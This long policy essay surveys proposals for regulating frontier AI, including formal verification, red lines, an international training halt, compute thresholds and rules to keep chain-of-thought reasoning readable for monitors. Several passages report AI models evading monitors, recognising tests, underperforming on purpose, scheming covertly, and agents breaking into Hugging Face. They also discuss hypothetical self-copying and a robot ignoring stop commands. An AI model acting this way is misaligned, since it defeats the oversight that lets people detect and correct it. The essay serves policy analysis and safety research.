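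In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning for this. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It then dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

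Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, gave another reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot break into. The change counts against a plan that needed both time and international agreement, but it doesn't show that the mathematics failed.

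Software is a sensible place to start because people can specify it fairly precisely, and the main obstacle has been cost. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. AI may make this far cheaper. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, existing models produced code with a valid proof 82% of the time in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% of the time in the other two.

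Another team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. As Ammann says, a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions.

The programme has so far delivered mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects that were meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Seven of them have closed. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the process. In 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software, which an independent team of attackers would test every eight weeks. In early December it had not announced the winners and was inviting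 further proposals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

All of this verification concerns software, including software that an LLM writes. None of it would prove that the LLM itself is safe.

### The burden of proof

Russell proposed a policy before the technology was ready. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) asked the Senate to make developers demonstrate rigorously that their systems are safe before release. Since nobody can yet define "safe" in general, he would start with red lines, which are obviously unacceptable kinds of behaviour. His examples are a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, revealing classified information that matters to national security, and defaming real people. A developer would have to prove that its system will not do these things. If the system did one of them, the developer would have to shut it down and withdraw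 it, and might also pay a fine.

Russell calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a system could cause harm without crossing any red line. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a numerical limit. Society would set a maximum acceptable rate for harm of a given size, and developers of the most dangerous systems would have to show that their systems stay below it.

Russell's rule differs from a duty to apply safeguards mainly when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. California's SB 53 lets a developer release such a model if it has published its framework and followed it. Russell's rule would forbid the release unless the developer could show that the model met the criteria. If a provider can't show this, he told the Senate, "so be it". OpenAI partly followed this approach when it applied stricter controls to Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical,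 but OpenAI itself decided what evidence was enough.

Russell compares his rule with those for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. The comparison with medicines suggests that developers could meet a burden of proof without a mathematical proof. Regulators approve drugs on the basis of clinical trials, and doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without understanding how they worked. Trials are less reliable for frontier models than for drugs, however, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

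### Could any present LLM pass?

Testing alone could not show that a model meets a strict numerical safety limit. Suppose a regulator allowed one serious breach per million tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model met this limit, a developer would need to run about 3 million representative tasks without a breach. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks, a monitor flagged single turns by Astra for serious misbehaviour about once in 1,600 tasks. These flags were not confirmed disasters. But even with no flags, the replay would have supported a limit of only about one in 18,000, and only for tasks like those in the test.

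Some red lines are harder to meet than others. No LLM could pass a defamation rule today, because whether a sentence defames someone depends partly on whether it is true, and nobody has a formal specification of truth. A strict version of this rule would probably remove every general chatbot from the market. A developer could keep classified information out of the training data, but it could not prove that a model would never work out a secret from public sources.

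A proof about break-ins is more realistic, because it could cover the software around the model. If verified software allowed a model only to exchange text with one user, the developer might be able to prove that the model could not copy itself to another computer on its own. The proof would have to cover the hardware too, and the model could still persuade the user to copy something by hand. Such a system would also be much less useful than today's agents, which people want because they can reach other computers.

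Today's LLMs therefore could not meet Russell's standard if it applies to the model alone, but a tightly confined system containing an LLM might meet it for one or two of the red lines. Such a system would add a safeguard without changing the model's design, so Russell's rule does not strictly require a new kind of AI. It would, however, prohibit the way companies sell LLMs now.

### Chips that refuse unproven software

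A law like this would not stop criminals or people who download open models. Russell proposed that every copy of an open model register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, but anyone who can edit the software could delete that code. He therefore also looks to hardware for enforcement, since only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips.

In his July 2023 testimony, Russell suggested that chips could refuse to run any software they could not verify was safe. At first, a chip might only check for a digital signature from an approved producer, as many browsers already do. Later, each program would carry its own proof of safety, an approach called proof-carrying code. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the chip could do it quickly, whoever wrote the program. This approach would also need no authority to decide who may write software, which should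 appeal to people who share LeCun's fear of concentrated power.

Russell admits that the switch would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Chips already in use would still run any program. LLMs pose a further difficulty because their dangerous abilities are in the weights, which the program that runs the model treats as data. That program is fairly short and ordinary, and a chip could check that it stays within its own memory. But a useful check would have to cover the weights as well, so someone would still need to specify and prove what the model will not do.

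Hardware with a narrower purpose is easier to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a synthesiser would protect people whichever model an attacker used, but only against the pathogens its designers had thought to block.

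## Those who would stop or narrow the systems

Russell would let a company release any system that it could prove met the rules. Other critics want companies to build less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants every country to stop work that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, wants developers to build systems for defined tasks. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would allow very powerful AI as long as it does not combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence.

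### Grown, not designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe today's models as "grown, not crafted", a phrase Soares discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Training sets billions or trillions of weights automatically, and nobody understands them well enough to write a goal into them.
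2. Training rewards success at long, difficult tasks, and a system that succeeds at these acts as though it has goals.
3. Many different goals would earn the same rewards in training, so a model probably won't end up with the ones its developers intended.
4. Developers fail to notice and fix the difference before the system is capable enough to resist them.
5. A superintelligence whose goals leave out human survival kills everyone, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect.

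Small systems already illustrate the third step. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about evolution. It gave people a taste for sugar because sugary food contained energy, but people now make sweeteners that contain almost none.

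MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, according to *The Problem*. Most researchers give much lower figures. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW, a broadcaster in Washington State, that the median among those surveyed is about 10%. That may be a little high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 38% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the median answer to that question was below 10%.

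Modest disagreements about each step can produce this gap. Someone who gives every step a 98% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 90% overall, while 63% per step gives about 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is enough to justify a halt, since societies guard against far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power.

### Can training instil the right goals?

One reply is that training does shape behaviour, as Astra's improved refusals show. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before it acted. In their tests, its rate of covert misbehaviour, such as withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

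Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023) that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution selected genes and had no direct influence on what any one brain learned, whereas developers adjust every parameter directly, choose the training data and can rerun the same model as often as they like. Breeders made dogs friendly without knowing anything about genes, so people can shape something even if it is grown.

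MIRI can accept most of this, because its claim is about goals and the evidence is about behaviour in tests. After Schoen and colleagues' training, o3 recognised more often that it was being tested, which explained part of the improvement. Training can also have unplanned effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave alarming answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans.

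These results make it less likely that a model's goals will be unrelated to what its developers wanted. They are much weaker evidence about how a model would behave once it could defeat its developers, which nobody can safely test.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers may not need to get the goals exactly right. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds to the book's claim that trained AIs will be too alien to be safe. His plan is to control an AI's motivations and options well enough that developers can use its work to make the next generation safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while systems able to solve it may already be dangerous. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan has less than a 10% chance of working.

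### Systems with no stated purpose

Gebru belongs to a camp that worries more about the harm AI already does, such as biased hiring, than about superintelligence. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about LLMs, Texas Public Radio reports. The paper, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, appeared in 2021 as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". It compares an LLM to a parrot because the model strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning.

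They objected in part to the training data. Developers were collecting so much internet text that nobody could document what it contained, which made it hard to say what a model was suited for or to trace the cause of a harmful answer. The paper recommended that developers select and document their data carefully, and consider before they start how a planned system fits its purpose and whom it might harm.

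Bender and another group of colleagues extended the argument to testing later that year, in "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark". They argued that any test consists of particular tasks, so a high score cannot show that a system is good at everything. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres applied this to safety in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), arguing that engineers test a product against the conditions it is meant for, and that a system meant for everything has no such conditions.

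For example, a hospital that orders software to transcribe doctors' notes can list the languages, accents and background noise it must handle, and the highest acceptable error rate. Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot that people will use for love letters, tax returns and chemistry. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. They also trace the ambition to build AGI to the eugenics movement, but their argument about testing does not depend on this.

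One reply is to test a general system one use at a time. A computer processor has no single purpose either, and engineers test the medical scanner or aircraft it goes into. Drug regulators likewise approve a medicine for particular conditions. A hospital could have an LLM summarise 5,000 discharge notes, ask doctors to check the summaries, and approve the model for that job alone.

Testing a system for each use works well when one organisation controls how people use it. It works less well for a public chatbot, whose users will find uses that nobody has tested. Giving a general model a narrow task also does not limit what the model is able to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a very specific task. Software that could only transcribe speech could not have broken in, whatever its instructions. Use-by-use testing is therefore a good answer to Gebru and Torres on ordinary reliability,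 but a poor one on what a model might do outside its task.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A Go program plays brilliantly without help, but it can only play Go. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but if it has no tools, a person has to act on what it writes. Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties "Tool AI" and thinks they could deliver most of the benefits people want, including new medicines.

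When he wrote this in March 2025, he thought autonomy was lagging behind the other two properties. Today's agents can do many hours of programming without help, so some frontier models may already be close to the combination he wants to prevent.

He proposes four measures:

- Developers account for all the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments cap both amounts, so that no system becomes too powerful or works too fast. Security features in the chips could help to enforce this.
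- Developers of systems that combine the three properties are strictly liable, which means that they pay for any harm even if they were careful. Developers of more limited systems get some protection from this liability.
- Regulation becomes stricter as the risk rises, and the most dangerous systems need extensive guarantees before anyone builds them.

The liability rule is tougher than Amodei's, under which a company pays only for harm it causes through carelessness. It would also give companies a financial reason to leave out one of the three properties.

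Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add back, by connecting a model to tools. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that companies will keep doing this because an AI that acts for itself is faster and more useful than one that waits for a person. A cap on computing power doesn't directly prevent this, because a model needs little extra training to use tools. Aguirre's caps therefore mainly limit intelligence and speed, and liability has to discourage autonomy. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, argues that AI would still be an enormous industry under the caps, because companies would improve and specialise smaller systems.

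### How an international halt would work

Scher and colleagues at MIRI reject both licensing and voluntary precautions because, if nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, regulators don't know either. They want a halt that could last decades. It would begin with the United States and China, which would each hold a veto, and other countries would join later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already included a draft moratorium.

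The agreement limits the computing power used in training because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues compare the limits with what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could do:

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, and only with techniques on an approved list | About a week to two years |
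| Over 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Over two years |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute where Anthropic's proposed law would begin to apply, and at roughly a thousandth of what today's frontier models use. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. The largest data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

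At the declared sites, inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the work operators had declared. They could also require slow cables between the chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables would largely prevent training while allowing existing services to continue.

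If one country suspected another of hiding a project, it could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. Penalties would start with sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members could use cyber or military force against a facility developing superintelligence if other methods had failed or in an emergency.

### Where the halt could fail

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing their 16-chip limit would therefore rely heavily on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

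It also relies on algorithms not improving much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could train a model in about 27 days that would take them two years now. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team reported that the computing power needed might instead fall 60-fold each year. At that rate, the same chips could train the same model in 12 days after only one year.

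For this reason the agreement also restricts research into better training methods and chips. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI without attracting attention.

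Existing models may be the biggest problem. Scher and colleagues designed their inspections to detect training, because in August 2025 no model obviously seemed able to speed up AI research much just by running. METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests this has changed. Inspectors might now have to check what people ask existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and could be impossible. This supports their case for acting early, but their draft now seems out of date.

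Countries that refused to join could also continue development. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The MIRI team answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or detect most outsiders. This is plausible while so few factories make the most advanced chips, but it becomes less plausible as China builds up its own supply.

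Governments could abuse a system that registers chips and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the present course worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close. If LeCun is right that LLMs will not lead to superintelligence, the surveillance would have much less benefit.

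MIRI admits that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. Its policy team suggests starting with shared information, a hotline and promises not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, however, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps, because they think the situation is already out of hand.

### The October statement and the Sanders bill

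In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Russell. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The statement leaves open how to define superintelligence and who would enforce the ban, which probably helped it attract signatures.

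Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

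*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what it can do. The definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, as well as any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A court might well decide that this describes Astra or Claude, which already match people at many tasks. The permanent ban would then cover products that millions of people use, leaving little advanced AI to pause.

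Sanders had already proposed a halt to data centre construction in March, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* judged the bill unlikely to pass, given the Trump administration's support for AI. Sanders has found an ally on the right in Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, who wants AI to develop more slowly. But Sanders seeks a treaty with China, whereas Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI technology. An agreement like MIRI's would require Chinese inspectors in American data centres, so the two could unite much more easily behind a domestic agency than a treaty.

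### If someone finds a safer design

MIRI's agreement would not end automatically if LawZero built a version of Bengio's Scientist AI that matched a frontier model and passed every test. MIRI suggests keeping it in place until there is a research field with years of success on this kind of problem, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. MIRI also thinks world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

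The agreement could even prevent anyone from finding the safer design. A frontier-scale Scientist AI would need far more than 10^24 operations and a training method that is not yet on any approved list. The research restrictions could also cover LeCun's world models if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, although robots for specific tasks would be exempt. The agreement's technical body could grant LawZero an exemption for safety work, but either the United States or China could veto it. An agreement meant to allow both a halt and a better design should probably include that exemption from the start.

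A permanent ban like Sanders' would apply even to a superintelligence that somebody had proved safe. The October statement is more flexible, because a convincing design could produce the scientific consensus it requires, though the public would still have to agree.

Gebru and Torres' objection would remain as long as the new system was general, since an honest predictor that answers every kind of question has no defined operating conditions either. Aguirre's objection would partly remain. He would allow a system with all three properties once someone could guarantee it was secure, and his website suggests that mathematical proof may be one of the few guarantees strong enough. But he also thinks a perfectly obedient AI could let a few companies absorb much of the economy, or could push rival countries towards war.

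### What inspectors would have to see

Enforcing these policies would require some of the same work as enforcing safeguards. Sanders' agency would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities at every stage, which is close to what Amodei wants from government testers and embedded evaluators. MIRI would place auditors inside some organisations too. Aguirre's liability rule would need people who can judge how autonomous and general a system is, which means examining its tools and permissions as well as its weights.

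Under the safeguards position, evaluators check whether a model's protections are good enough, and most proposals would publish at least some of the findings. Inspectors under MIRI's agreement would mainly check where the chips are and whether anyone is using them to train models. The agreement would keep the results of any model tests secret by default, because they could show others how to make progress.

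Counting operations is easier than judging a safety case, but Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Amodei's waiting period involves a similar difficulty. To confirm that a company is not using its newest model to build the next one, an evaluator has to see what the company's chips are doing.

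A halt would also cover many more places than safeguards laws, which apply to a handful of companies. A 16-chip limit would reach well-funded university laboratories. A government with a complete register of chips could also use it to enforce a waiting period or Aguirre's caps. Evaluators who work only inside the largest companies would not find 100 chips in a rented warehouse.

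## Can a law regulate how a model is designed?

A halt or a cap on computing power limits how much anyone can build. A government that accepts only part of the critics' case could instead regulate how models are designed, for example by permitting LLMs but requiring developers to keep the models' written reasoning readable. Regulators in other industries have long had to choose between rules about design and rules about results.

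### Results and designs

A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company, while a design rule prescribes the method. For example, a building code might require a wall to resist fire for an hour, or it might require two layers of plasterboard of a certain thickness. The fire-resistance rule gives builders more freedom, but someone has to test it by burning a sample wall, whereas an inspector can check the plasterboard with a ruler.

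A performance rule works only if the regulator can measure the result and the product behaves in use as it did in the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A frontier model may detect a test even though nobody programmed it to. Rescorla, a security engineer, writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that a model can also pass its tests and still misbehave on an input very similar to ones it was trained on.

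Design rules are easier to check, but they go out of date. Until 1983, US rules required cars to have sealed headlamps in a few standard sizes, which kept out the replaceable-bulb lamps that European drivers had used for years. Companies can also evade design rules, and the rules can ban harmless products. If a law banned transformers, a company could switch to a slightly different network with the same dangers, while harmless translation software that uses transformers would become illegal.

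Neither of the main frontier laws bans a design. SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The AI Act is closer to a performance rule because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but it sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain. Both laws' definitions of the models they cover also rest on assumptions about design.

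### Which models the laws cover

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models. The definition reproduced with its *Article 51* requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, and the stricter duties apply. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

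AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on "a broad data set", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, including any used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. In both laws, training compute matters only if the model is general. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists weather models as an example of models that probably fall outside the EU's definition, and notes that the guidelines do not define "significant generality".

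### A planner that learned from video

Suppose a company builds the kind of planner LeCun proposes, with a JEPA world model, and uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train it on video. That is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's. The planner controls a robot and produces no text, pictures or video.

The planner would therefore not count as general-purpose under the Commission's rough guide. But the guide isn't binding, and the planner could still count if it performed many different tasks well. A planner that only moved boxes would probably fall outside the Act, like a weather model, but one that could also run a chemical plant, assemble furniture and help nurses lift patients would probably be covered.

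The company would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that the planner is less capable than the most advanced models, which write software and prove theorems. The Commission would have to compare a robot's planner with a chatbot without an obvious scale for doing so.

A small change made for safety could make the law more likely to cover the model. If the company built speech into the planner so that workers could ask what the robot was about to do, the model would generate language and fit the Commission's guide.

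Under California's SB 53, video from all over the internet would probably count as broad data, but "generality of output" is harder to judge because the planner only outputs movement, which can achieve almost anything. The law doesn't define the phrase, so a court might have to.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only moves boxes | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Planner for many kinds of physical work | Probably covered | Uncertain |
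| Is 2 × 10^26 above the threshold for the strictest duties? | Yes, 20 times | Yes, twice, but those duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| Can the regulator cover a model below the threshold? | Yes, by designating it | No, the Legislature would have to change the law |

The revenue condition matters because a new kind of AI may well come from a start-up. If SB 53 covered the planner, a company with little revenue would have to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

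Some of the duties would make little sense for a planner, because it never communicates. California's transparency report must list the languages a model supports, and a planner would support none. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

Other duties would suit the robot better than they suit a chatbot. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model doing something, without meaningful human supervision, that would be murder or assault if a person did it. If the robot ignored a stop command and broke a worker's arm, the company would have to report a loss of control because someone was injured.

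Neither law specifically requires the company to disclose how often the planner's world model misses a danger or what its guardrail costs rule out, the two facts an inspector would most want to know. The company could include both in its risk assessment, but a regulator used to LLMs might not think to ask for them. EU machinery law would fill part of this gap, but its new requirements for AI will not apply until August 2028, according to Mondaq.

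### The dispute over computing power

Most of the planner's difficulties come from the generality tests. The compute thresholds apply to the planner as they do to any other model, because an operation used on video counts the same as one used on text. Critics of these thresholds object instead that computing power is a poor guide to danger.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers an incentive to use less computing power, and that newer architectures such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, make this easier.

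Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if a planner takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, one with the same abilities and dangers would take about 7 × 10^25 in a year, which is below California's threshold. In three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's as well.

Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them will be far behind the frontier by then. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. It would cover a steadier number of models, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what competitors were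 training.

Supporters mostly defend compute thresholds as a filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation, because they spare small developers. A company can also tell before training whether a threshold will apply to it.

This defence is convincing as long as the threshold only decides which developers have to answer questions, but it is much weaker if people treat models below it as safe. The EU can partly correct for this by designating smaller models, a power California doesn't have.

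The thresholds in these laws need updating over time. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Only the Legislature can adopt its recommendations (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

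### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A model's chain of thought is the written reasoning that monitors read. In 2025, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Bengio, argued that developers should try to keep it readable (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*).

Their main argument comes from the structure of the transformer. For each token, the calculation passes through the layers in one direction. The model can send a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing it as a token and reading it back. A model with 100 layers can therefore take at most about 100 steps in a row before it writes something. Harder problems need longer chains of steps, so part of the reasoning has to appear in the text. People can usually follow that text because the model learned to write from human language.

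This can stop being true in several ways:

- Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not clear English, so with enough of it the reasoning may drift into a private shorthand.
- If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while it does the same things as before.
- A new architecture may let the model reason at length in its activations without writing anything.

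A looped transformer is a step towards the last of these. It sends its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so a 100-layer model that makes eight passes could take about 800 steps between tokens. Press reports in September 2026 said that Astra uses this design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says some safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy OpenAI and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper.

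OpenAI's tests of Astra found "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models like Astra could evade the company's monitors, based mostly on tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. OpenAI saw no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

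That fits the 2025 argument, since hard tasks would still force the model to write. But it doesn't show that the loops caused the decline, because a more capable model may be able to do more before it needs to write anything, whatever its architecture.

### Writing the rule and checking it

A strict design rule would cap the number of steps a model can take between tokens. An inspector with access to the code could count the layers and the passes through them. The cap would have to cover both, because 200 layers used once allow as many steps as 100 layers used twice. Nobody knows what limit would be safe, though, and the safe limit would probably fall as models learned to do more with each step.

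The cap is meant to preserve a safeguard for LLMs. If it applied to every kind of AI, it would also ban LeCun's planner, a proposed replacement for LLMs that does all its reasoning in numbers people cannot read. Legislators could apply the cap to LLMs alone, but then they would have to define an LLM, and companies would have a reason to build something that fell just outside the definition.

Another design rule would forbid developers from rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. To check this, an inspector would need the training code and logs, because the finished model's answers would not reliably reveal a violation. Korbak and colleagues are wary of such firm commitments because they think training a model to reason in safer ways might be worth making its reasoning somewhat harder to read.

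A performance rule would avoid these problems by measuring how much the reasoning helps a monitor. Suppose evaluators collect 500 test runs in which an agent broke a rule. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions catches 300 of them, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 450, so the reasoning raises the detection rate by 30 percentage points. If the next model's figures are 300 and 360, its reasoning adds only 12 points, and a regulator could demand another safeguard before release. The developer of a planner could meet the same rule by building a monitor that reads the planner's internal predictions.

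*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer resources, in which an ordinary LLM scores a model's chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores are useful for research but risky as legal requirements, because a company could train its model to score well without making the chain of thought reflect any more accurately how the model reaches its answers.

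Even a good score for written reasoning doesn't cover what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore says developers would also need to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. Evaluators could test this by giving the model dangerous tasks without letting it write any reasoning, but the model might recognise the test and fail on purpose.

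Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how readable a model's reasoning needs to be. They ask developers to publish readability scores in system cards, consider them before training or releasing a model, and explain any decision to use an architecture whose reasoning cannot be monitored. A law could make these steps compulsory now, which would give regulators the data they need to set a minimum later.

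### Disclosing the architecture

Gary McGraw, the security researcher who blamed OpenAI's sandbox for the Hugging Face break-in, wants regulators to make companies disclose their models' architecture, training data and testing methods instead of telling them what they may build, according to The Indian Express.

The EU already requires developers to document a model's architecture, training process, data, tests and energy use, and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training data. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose the architecture, so a developer could adopt a looped transformer without mentioning it in its report to the state. This matters in cases like Astra, where safety researchers were reacting to press reports about its design.

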